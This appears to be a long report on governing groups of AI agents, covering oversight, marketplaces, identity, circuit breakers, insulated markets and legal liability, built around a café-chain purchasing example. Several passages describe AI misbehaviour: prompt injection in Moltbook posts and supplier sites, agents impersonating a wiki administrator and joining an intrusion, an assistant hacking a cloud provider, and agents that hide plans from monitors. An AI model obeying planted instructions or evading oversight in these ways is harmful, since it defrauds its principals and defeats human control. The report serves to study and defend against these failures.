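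Oversight will probably fail first, because agents can produce far more work than people can check. Suppose 40 purchasing agents each request 15 approvals an hour. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request can handle 30 an hour, so checking them all would take 20 reviewers. If there are only two, they will probably start approving requests without reading them, and the log will still show that a person approved every one.

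The chain can let a program approve small, reversible orders, and it can slow the agents down when the review queue gets too long. To test the reviewers, it can slip orders with known errors into the queue and count how many they catch. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they don't lose the skills they need to judge the agents' work.

### When several organisations share rules

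The chain now lets its purchasing agent negotiate with suppliers' agents on an online marketplace. The marketplace's agreement sets out what each company must do, and shared infrastructure, such as message formats and identity checks, enforces part of it.

Evaluation is the first practice to fail here, before the agents start trading. The chain could previously test all its agents together, but the suppliers are unlikely to hand over theirs. The marketplace can solve this by running joint tests, in which every company enters its agents in a realistic copy of the market. Without joint tests, the chain can build imitations of the suppliers' agents, but the results will depend on how well it guesses how the real ones behave.

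Structured handoffs are also less reliable between companies. Reid and colleagues give the example of an order with three fields: coffee, a quantity of 18, and delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. Each agent has used the form correctly by its own company's standards. The agreement therefore has to define units and date formats, and both agents should restate the terms in full before they commit.

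Mistakes are harder to undo at this tier because the other company acts on them. Suppose the chain gives its agent a $20,000 limit, realises during a negotiation that it meant $10,000, and corrects the figure in its own system. If the agent checked its limit only at the start, it may still agree to pay $18,000. The supplier has done nothing wrong and may already have shipped the goods. Rechecking the limit just before the purchase would prevent this error.

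A cooling-off period lets both companies catch errors that the check misses, but only if someone reviews the orders during that time. It also slows trade and can be abused. For example, a buyer could order from five suppliers and cancel all but the cheapest order, so the marketplace may need to charge for cancellations or limit their number.

The chain should also give its agent as little information as possible that could hurt the chain if it leaked. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases, despite instructions to protect it. A supplier that learns the chain's budget can drive a harder bargain, as in the test by Huang and colleagues. The chain could store the highest price it would pay in a separate program that only accepts or rejects proposed deals, so that the agent never sees the figure. A supplier could still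 estimate it by making many offers, so the program should also limit how many it answers.

To investigate a failed order, the companies need to combine their logs. Each company can sign its own part, so that nobody can alter it later without the others noticing. The signature commits the company to its account but does not prove that the account is true. The companies also need to use the same identifier for each agent, or an investigator may be unable to tell that two entries concern the same agent.

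Oversight has a similar gap, because each company can watch its own agents but not the pattern they form with other companies' agents. Only the marketplace, or a body set up jointly by the companies, can see the whole market. The agreement should also require companies to report incidents to one another. If a supplier's agent passes on a malicious instruction, a quick report from the first victim could protect the other buyers. Companies have little reason to publish such reports voluntarily, because doing so may damage their reputations. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly record harms that are already public, and miss failures that companies discover internally.

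A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically slows or pauses activity when some measure crosses a threshold. Suppose one supplier lowers its price slightly and thousands of purchasing agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price in response, the agents all move to the next cheapest supplier, and the cycle starts again. The marketplace can require a short delay between a decision and an order, then limit the number of orders, and finally pause trading if the swings continue. Stock exchanges use similar rules. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which roughly $1 trillion of share value temporarily disappeared.

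Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the exact thresholds secret, at least for overuse of a shared resource, so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. But secrecy also prevents honest companies from planning around a pause or checking that the operator applies the rule fairly. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what the circuit breaker measures and let an independent auditor see the thresholds.

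### When nobody governs the whole

If the marketplace has no suitable coffee, the chain could let its agent search the open web and buy from any supplier it finds. Attribution is the first practice to fail there, because the chain may not know who runs the supplier's agent, or even whether it is dealing with an agent. Without attribution, the other practices are weaker too. The chain cannot confirm that a stranger's agent has permission to sell, and cannot report a cheat who returns under a new name.

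Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile, even if it seems cooperative, because cooperation is easy to fake and a single bad agent can do a lot of damage. In one experiment they cite, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate among agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

The chain still has full control over its own agent. It can cap spending, restrict which tools and sites the agent may use, and require a person to approve the first order from any new supplier. The agent should also treat text from outside as information rather than instructions. If a supplier's website contains an instruction for visiting agents to send their login details to an address, the agent's software should block the message even if the model tries to send it.

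### Fake identities and agent credentials

In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. Suppose the purchasing agent finds a coffee supplier with 40 good reviews from 40 different agents. If the supplier runs 37 of those agents itself, only three reviews are independent of the supplier, but the purchasing agent cannot tell this from the review count. The same method can fake a majority in a vote or make a single seller look like several competitors.

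Security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, the forum for personal agents, to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each. Reid and colleagues treat this as evidence of fabricated identities. That may be right in many cases, but a person can also run many agents without pretending that they are independent. Either way, agreement among a thousand Moltbook agents does not establish that a thousand people agree.

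Another study found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents in Moltbook posts, including 60 duplicate posts by one author. A flaw also let anyone edit existing posts, so a post could become malicious after an agent had checked it. According to Friedman's *The Moltbook Moment*, Moltbook went offline temporarily to fix its security and forced a reset of the keys its agents used. It could do this because it had an operator, whereas the wider web has no operator that could reset every agent's keys.

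The best defence against Sybil attacks is to tie each agent's identity to a principal. The purchasing agent could then see that the same company runs 37 of the 40 reviewers, and count them as one. Identifying the principal is also more practical than identifying the agent, because the café chain stays the same principal however many copies of an agent it runs. Agents are harder to identify because they have no bodies and can copy, split and merge, and a "single" agent is often several running copies based on more than one model (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*).

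By August 2026, the technical standards for this existed, but few agents had an identity that strangers could rely on. These are the main parts:

- Decentralised identifiers let an agent prove that it controls a particular identifier, without one central registry.
- Verifiable credentials are signed statements about the holder. For example, one could state that the café chain allows this agent to spend up to $10,000.
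- Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself when it contacts a website.
- Payment systems such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, let merchants and banks recognise that an agent is making a purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems.

A credential is only as trustworthy as its issuer, and agents have no widely trusted issuer. Reid and colleagues compare this with the web, where encrypted connections became almost universal after a non-profit, Let's Encrypt, began issuing free certificates automatically. No organisation yet does the same for agents. Companies can issue identities to agents on their own platforms, but have little reason to issue them to agents that people run themselves.

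Cancelling a credential is difficult when no central service keeps track of everyone who might accept it. The usual solution is to make credentials expire quickly. Shortening a credential's lifetime from a day to an hour means a thief can use it for at most an hour, but an agent that runs continuously then needs 24 new credentials a day instead of one.

Even a perfect identity system would not stop every Sybil attack. One person could recruit others to lend their names, and a company could set up subsidiaries. Requiring proof that each principal is a real and unique person would make this harder, but such checks usually rely on official documents or phone numbers, are expensive to run worldwide, and would take away the privacy of people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A credential also identifies an agent's principal without showing that the agent will behave well.

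### Capture, unreadable messages and stale tests

Agents on open networks can change the infrastructure that other agents rely on. For instance, the purchasing agent might look for a price comparison tool in a public registry. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK AI Security Institute in which the share of such tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. AI-written tools are not necessarily worse, but registry operators may be unable to check so many. A publisher can sign a tool to prove where it came from, but a signed tool can still be harmful, so the agent should still distrust what it returns.

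Capture occurs when some agents gain so much influence over a registry, a reputation system or a set of customs that their advantage sustains itself. Suppose purchasing agents always buy coffee from the supplier with the most good reviews. An established supplier gets more orders and therefore more reviews, so a new supplier with better coffee never gets its first order. This can happen without any cheating. Language models that summarise reviews also tend to give praise more weight than criticism, which makes reputation scores too high.

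A registry's operator can limit the weight of old reviews, reserve some orders for newcomers or reset the scores. These measures also reduce the advantage that good suppliers have earned, so the operator should apply them gradually. Such capture remains mostly a theoretical risk, and Reid and colleagues say nobody has observed it at scale. But agents have taken over smaller shared spaces, such as the old German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how they also impersonated one of the wiki's administrators.

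Agents' messages can become unreadable to people even if no agent is hiding anything. Abbreviations save time and money, and agents that keep adapting to one another may develop a shorthand that people cannot follow. Within a company or a marketplace, someone has the authority to require plain language. On an open network, the café chain can only make its own agent refuse messages that people cannot read, and it may lose some deals as a result.

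The chain can also require its agent to attach a plain explanation to each deal. The explanation may not match what the agent did, so the chain should compare it with the order and the payment. Another program can rephrase messages, which removes some hidden signals but not all. Developers should avoid rewarding agents for looking good to a monitor, since this could train them to hide their plans.

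Tests go out of date on open networks because the agents change the conditions the tests were meant to copy. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of other agents. Six months later, dozens of agents compete for the same slots, respond faster and have adapted to one another's strategies. Even if the booking agent has not changed, the old result is now a poor predictor of its performance.

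One suggested remedy is to compare the agent's behaviour with its own earlier behaviour. This can reveal that the agent has changed, but not that it has failed to adapt to a new market, so the company also needs to update its simulated market regularly. Neither method can rule out a hidden ability in someone else's agent, because no number of tests can prove that an agent is unable to do something.

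### Better agents or better surroundings

Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that making each model safer would not be enough to avoid these problems. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten carry on and return with a catch. If nobody punishes the ten, fewer captains may turn back next time. Well-behaved agents could face the same disadvantage, because some agents will always have different values or none. They add that even if every agent is aligned, meaning that it acts in line with human values, the group may not be.

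Some experimental evidence supports this last point. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of aligned models with single models on 12 tasks set in an AI consultancy and an AI software team. The teams produced more useful solutions but were also more misaligned. Two business settings are too few to show that this holds for groups in general.

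Safer agents should still make groups safer, as Bariach and Law accept. Reid and colleagues cite a study of agents working in sequence, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A more reliable first agent would have helped the whole group. A developer can also improve its own model without anyone else's agreement, and the improvement reaches every group that uses the model. But it cannot improve agents that run on other companies' models, so the agents' surroundings matter as well.

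The Cosmos Institute's *Of Swarms and Sand Gods* takes a similar position. It argues that models still need to be aligned when work is divided among separate agents, but that alignment becomes partly a problem of designing institutions, just as a company does not rely only on its employees' good character. Law leads research at the Cosmos Institute, so this is not an independent second opinion.

### Narrowing agents or keeping them apart

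The simplest way to change an agent's surroundings is to give it less to do. Reid and colleagues describe this as one of two options for a company operating on an open network. The café chain could let its agent collect prices from any website but not place orders or download tools. This requires no cooperation from anyone else, and a mistake would probably waste only a little time. However, people have to do the rest of the work. Limiting what an agent can do suits routine tasks such as processing forms, but it would remove much of the reason for using a general-purpose agent.

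Another option is to keep groups of agents away from the systems they could damage. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes insulated markets in which agents trade with one another but have no direct access to the open internet, the financial system or critical infrastructure. Data would enter through approved channels, and people would check code, payments and messages before they took effect outside the market.

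The proposal addresses the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in a single model. For example, three agents might together produce a financial report that none could write alone, with one finding the company's filings, another extracting the figures and a third analysing them. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this joint ability. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring networks for tasks that the agents can solve together but not individually.

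Insulation has two weaknesses. People who check everything that leaves the market will be overloaded, like the café chain's reviewers. The barrier can also have unnoticed gaps, such as the software service through which OpenAI's supposedly separate agents found one another in July 2026.

For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues make insulation only one part of a four-layer system: market design, safety of the individual agents, monitoring, and regulation. Suppose each layer misses 10% of dangerous events. If the layers fail independently, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four, but if they all miss the same events, one in ten gets through. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents it watches may therefore add less protection than it seems to.

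### Designing markets and institutions for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies*, an earlier paper by much of the same team, gives more detail on how such markets might work. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a large agent economy to emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They would prefer one designed deliberately. Agents could trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would be less likely to spread. A completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to affect the outside world to be of any use. No single company or government can decide how open the whole agent economy will be, since this depends on everyone who connects to it.

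The paper also suggests giving every user the same budget, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose two agents each have 100 credits to bid for delivery slots. Agent A pays 60 for the morning slot and has 40 left. Agent B's user wants the morning slot less, so agent B pays 10 for the afternoon slot and has 90 left. The result passes Dworkin's test of fairness, the envy test, if neither user would prefer the other's slot and remaining credits to their own.

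Equal budgets do not make the agents equally good at bidding. If a stronger agent won the morning slot for 15 credits because agent B had misjudged its user's wishes, agent B's user might well envy the result. People without agents would have no say in the allocation. Fair allocation can also reduce the total benefit, a loss that economists call the price of fairness. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and the scheme remains a proposal.

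Other researchers focus on rules and enforcement rather than markets. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an article in *Science* (2026), argues that future progress will depend on designing institutions in which people and agents cooperate, rather than only on stronger models. The best evidence for this approach comes from the pricing experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which automatic penalties worked far better than a written ban. But in that experiment, a single program watched every seller and collected every fine. The café chain's marketplace could copy this arrangement, but nobody has the authority to collect fines on an open network.

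### Polycentric governance

Polycentric governance means that several independent authorities make rules in one domain, with none in overall charge. The idea owes much to the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom showed that communities can often avoid overusing these resources without central government control or private ownership. Arrangements that lasted tended to have clear membership, rules that suited local conditions and that users could help change, monitoring, penalties that increased with repeated offences, and cheap ways to settle disputes.

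Most of these rules have an equivalent for agents. Credentials can show who is a member, shared logs can support monitoring, and a registry can warn an agent, then limit its access, then exclude it. Several registries and identity services could each set their own rules, and agents could choose which to join. To take part, the café chain's agent would have to connect to services it trusts, find suppliers that follow the same standards, and verify that they do.

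The main advantage is that companies can start without waiting for a world authority. A few suppliers and buyers could adopt a standard, and others might join to trade with them. Having several authorities also limits the damage if agents capture one of them.

But Ostrom's rules are harder to apply to agents than to villagers. Fishers who share a bay usually know one another and cannot easily move away. An agent can leave after cheating and return under a new name, so higher penalties won't deter it unless its identity is tied to its principal. Polycentric governance therefore depends on solving this identity problem. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to do this, though none has taken it on.

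Controls are also weak in emergencies. If a malicious tool spreads through five registries, all five operators have to remove it, and a single slow operator can keep it in circulation. Operators have no established forum for coordinating such a shutdown, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted other companies' business. Operators could agree on a procedure in advance, including who may trigger a pause and how long it lasts.

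For now, the café chain would do best to combine these approaches. Its agent could search the open web for suppliers but have no power to spend money there. It could place orders only on the marketplace, where the chain can cancel a mistaken order and knows whom to complain to. The chain could give the agent more freedom once enough suppliers have credentials from an issuer the chain trusts.

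## Assigning legal responsibility for what a group of agents does

When controls fail and a single agent causes harm, a court deciding who should bear the loss can usually start with the company that runs it. But if several companies' agents cause the harm together, each company may be able to argue that it did nothing wrong.

Suppose a café chain, a supermarket and a restaurant group use agents to book refrigerated vans from the same courier. The courier's booking system can handle 100 requests a minute, and each customer may send up to 80. One morning, each agent sends 60 requests in the same minute. The 180 requests crash the system, and a florist who cannot book a van loses $30,000 worth of flowers. Each agent followed its instructions and stayed within the courier's limit for each customer, and none would have crashed the system alone.

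The florist may have a contract with the courier, but that contract may exclude liability for crashes. The florist has no contract with the other three companies, so to recover money from them it would have to rely on tort, the branch of law that covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

### Why fault, causation and foreseeability are hard to prove

The most likely claim is negligence. The florist would have to show that a company owed the florist a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than 20 legal experts how such rules apply to agents and summarised their discussions in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026).

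Fault is hard to prove because nobody has settled which safeguards a reasonable company would give an agent that makes its own plans. The florist could argue that a careful company would have made its agent slow down when the booking system was responding slowly. The companies could reply that they obeyed the courier's limit and could not see one another's traffic. An agent may also cause harm even if everyone involved takes reasonable care, as IMDA's experts recognised, and negligence law then leaves the loss with the victim.

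To establish causation, courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. If the café chain's agent had sent nothing, the other two would still have sent 120 requests and crashed the system. The same is true of each company, so each can say that its agent made no difference.

English law has a partial answer. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, published its final statement on liability for AI harms. The statement is not binding, but courts will probably consider it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a claimant may need to show only that each wrongdoer "materially contributed" to the damage. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) describe the taskforce's example, in which two waste plants, one using AI, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution above a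 threshold. But the principle applies only to parties that breached a duty of care, so the florist would still have to prove fault.

The florist also needs evidence of what the agents did. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites a study in which the best AI method identified the agent that caused the failure in only 53.5% of cases, and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts spent more than 30 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of cases. The experts had the full logs, whereas the florist would have to obtain records from four companies. Even full records may not show that one company was responsible. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of forums such as Moltbook, where an agent may absorb a harmful strategy from thousands of others.

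Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle to liability than it seems. IMDA's experts noted that liability generally depends on whether a company could foresee the type of harm, not the exact way it came about. A company can foresee that too many requests will crash a booking system, even without knowing which agents will send them. A harder case is IMDA's example of a personal assistant that hacks a cloud provider while trying to book its user a place in a class. Some experts argued that companies already know agents are unpredictable and so accept this risk. But if "something unexpected" counted as a foreseeable type of harm, the foreseeability requirement would hardly limit liability.

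### Who could pay

Each party in the courier example could have done something to prevent the crash, but there is an obstacle to making any of them pay.

| Party | What it could have done | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Train the model to slow down when a service struggles | It has little knowledge of how each customer will use the model |
| Deployers (the three companies) | Set a lower limit for their agents | They obeyed the courier's limit |
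| Platform operator (the courier) | Cap the total number of requests | Its terms may exclude liability |
| Users (the employees who instruct the agents) | Watch the agents and stop them | They cannot watch all the time |
| The group of agents | Slow down together | It has no legal status or money |

IMDA's experts thought responsibility should generally depend on each party's control, its access to information and how close it is to the end user. In this case, those factors favour holding the courier responsible, because only the courier could see all the traffic. An open network may have no operator who can see all the traffic.

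How a court divides the loss also affects what companies do next time. Suppose each of the three must pay $10,000, however careful it was. For $500, a company could make its agent drop to 10 requests a minute when the system slows down. If only one company does this, the agents still send 130 requests and the system crashes, so that company has wasted its $500. If two do it, the total falls to 80 and the system survives. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for nobody to spend the money. If the courier had to pay the full $30,000 instead, it would gain by spending, say, $2,000 on a cap.

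### The rules that could apply

Negligence has the advantage of rewarding care. In the example, a company that had spent the $500 could escape liability even if the others had not, so each would have a reason to spend it whatever the others did. This works only if companies know in advance what courts will expect of them. The main objection is that victims have to prove fault in systems they cannot inspect.

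Strict liability avoids this by making a defendant pay for harm it caused even without fault. It gives companies a reason to make agents safer and to use fewer of them where the risk is high. But it treats careful and careless companies alike, and some of IMDA's experts feared that open-ended liability would keep companies out of useful markets. They discussed limiting it to high-risk uses, capping the amount, or restricting it to harm within one or two steps of the agent.

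Product liability is a form of strict liability for defective products. Courts can apply it to a single faulty agent, but in the courier example each agent may have worked as designed. Another problem, according to a post by Srinivasan (2026) for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, is that the rules for products made of several companies' parts assume someone chose the parts in advance. An agent may instead choose other agents while it works.

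Agency law makes a principal responsible for what others do on its behalf. The argument for applying it to AI is that a company that benefits from an agent's work should also be liable for its mistakes, which would encourage companies to limit what their agents may do. In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao (2026) compares an agent that drifts from its task to an employee who goes off on private business, and proposes using the log to find where the agent departed from what its user had authorised. But the UK taskforce concludes that a company cannot be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because vicarious liability requires another person who is liable, and an AI agent is not a legal person. There is an exception when the company itself owes a duty that it cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely.

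Under joint and several liability, the florist could claim the whole $30,000 from any company found liable, which could then seek contributions from the others. This spares victims the work of dividing the blame and gives companies a reason to keep good logs and choose their partners carefully. However, a rich company that contributed little may have to pay the share of one that went bankrupt. Srinivasan suggests a related rule: courts would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. That could work for a system with a coordinating agent, but the courier example doesn't have one.

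Compulsory insurance would ensure that someone can pay. It would also encourage safety if insurers charged riskier companies more. The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 uses this approach for self-driving cars. The insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. A policy brief by interface uses vehicle law as a model for agents, because that law shifts responsibility from drivers to manufacturers as cars become more autonomous.

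The main difficulty is that many agents may fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance each year of a $100,000 claim. The expected cost is $1 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will rarely be more than $2 million. But if all the companies use the same model and a single fault affects them all, the insurer faces a 1% chance of paying $100 million.

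### Whether the group itself could be responsible

If no person or company is fully responsible, one possibility is to hold the group responsible. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known account of how a group can be an agent in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. In an October 2026 interview, Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Christian List on Swarms*, report List's three conditions:

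- The group has a representation of its environment.
- It has goals.
- It can act on its environment to pursue those goals.

A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd walking down a street does not. Cooperation is not enough either. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List describes villagers who work together on a public project but remain separate agents. List argues that we have reason to treat a group as an agent when we cannot otherwise explain its behaviour well.

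A group's decisions can also differ from those of its members. Suppose three agents must decide whether to order from a supplier, and should order only if the supplier is reliable and the price is fair.

| | Is the supplier reliable? | Is the price fair? | Order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

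A majority accepts each condition for ordering, but a majority also votes against the order. If the group votes only on the conditions, it avoids this contradiction but places an order that two of its three members oppose. List and Pettit use formal results of this kind to argue that a group's attitudes do not simply reduce to those of its members.

The three agents in the courier example fail List's test because they have no common goal or shared picture of their situation. The agents in the July 2026 incident are a better candidate for a group agent, since they had shared records and a common aim. But for many of them this aim also served their own tasks, which makes them more like List's villagers. The case for treating them as a group agent is therefore plausible but weak.

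In the interview, List describes a study of multiple-choice exams in which an imaginary student who always gave the class's most common answer did much better on average than the real students. Combining answers in this way improves performance without giving the class any goals, so good results alone do not show that a group has goals.

In List's account, an agent is responsible only if it can judge right from wrong and act on that judgement, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. Companies can build these abilities into their procedures, for example through ethics committees. In July, the agents vetoed one email on ethical grounds while taking part in a much larger intrusion, so they had no reliable procedure of this kind.

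List and Pettit's account matters for the law because blaming only individuals can leave a gap in responsibility. List cites the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Holding the company itself liable could have closed this gap. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law as a model for collectives of AI agents.

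The comparison with a company fails when someone tries to collect compensation, because a self-organised group may have no bank account or directors. According to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari raised this objection after Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies. An AI agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison. A law could require agents to hold money, but someone would have to provide it. Several US states have introduced bills to rule out legal personhood for AI.

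Legal personhood for AI agents may also be unnecessary. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) summarises an argument that non-human legal persons, such as companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through people whom the law can question and replace. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, conclude that attributing an AI agent's actions to people achieves the same practical aims as personhood.

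Even if a group of AI agents met List's conditions, the people behind it would not escape responsibility. List argues that those who design, authorise or operate an AI system can still be responsible for their part. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, can take responsibility, backed by money or insurance. For groups with several owners, this would mean naming a representative before the agents start work. This requirement would do little about groups that form unplanned.

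### What the law covers in late 2026

The EU AI Act sets safety and transparency duties but does not give victims a right to compensation. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to agents, which are not a separate category. Transparency rules have applied since August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

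Most of these duties apply to individual systems and models. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Nugteren points out that this does not cover the risks that arise when separately controlled agents interact. Providers of high-risk systems must analyse how their systems interact with others, but they have no mechanism for sharing what they find. After an incident, each provider reports only what it finds in its own logs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to test for collusion and miscoordination, but only by testing individual models.

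The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to helping victims. It covers defective AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to the product at issue, and a victim can claim the full amount from any of several liable companies. But the victim must still show that at least one product was defective. The directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for business, so it would not cover the florist's stock. The EU has dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

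English law leaves the question open. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the UK taskforce did not settle how contracts between the companies behind several agents would affect claims by outsiders such as the florist.

Congress has been slow to pass laws on AI, so victims in the United States mostly have to sue under existing law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 that prioritises agent identity, but standards do not determine who pays for harm. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan observes that the law follows a single-agent model and does not specify how to divide liability among several companies.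 In the courier example, AB 316 would stop the café chain from blaming its agent but not from blaming the supermarket.

Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. According to Nugteren, it recognises that one agent's mistakes can quickly spread to others. But it is guidance and does not settle who must compensate victims. Most of IMDA's experts thought existing law could handle many cases, though the example they worked through involved only one agent.

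In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore court ruled on trades between programs belonging to different companies. A technical fault had led one program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court upheld the trades because the programmer of the selling program had not known about the mistake when writing it. One judge dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an error. Judging a trade by the programmer's knowledge makes less sense for language-model agents, which may make choices that no programmer considered.

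Nugteren suggests leaving collusion to competition law, but competition law has a gap too. EU and US bans on price-fixing generally require an agreement or other coordination between companies. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines make companies responsible for illegal pricing by their algorithms, but they do not make every high price illegal. US federal authorities and states have acted mainly against shared software. In November 2025, the Department of Justice proposed a settlement that would stop the software company RealPage from using competitors' current private data to set rents. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Separate agents that learn to punish each other's price cuts may fall outside all these rules. A forced-deviation test could reveal this punishment, but it would not prove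 that the sellers had agreed to anything.
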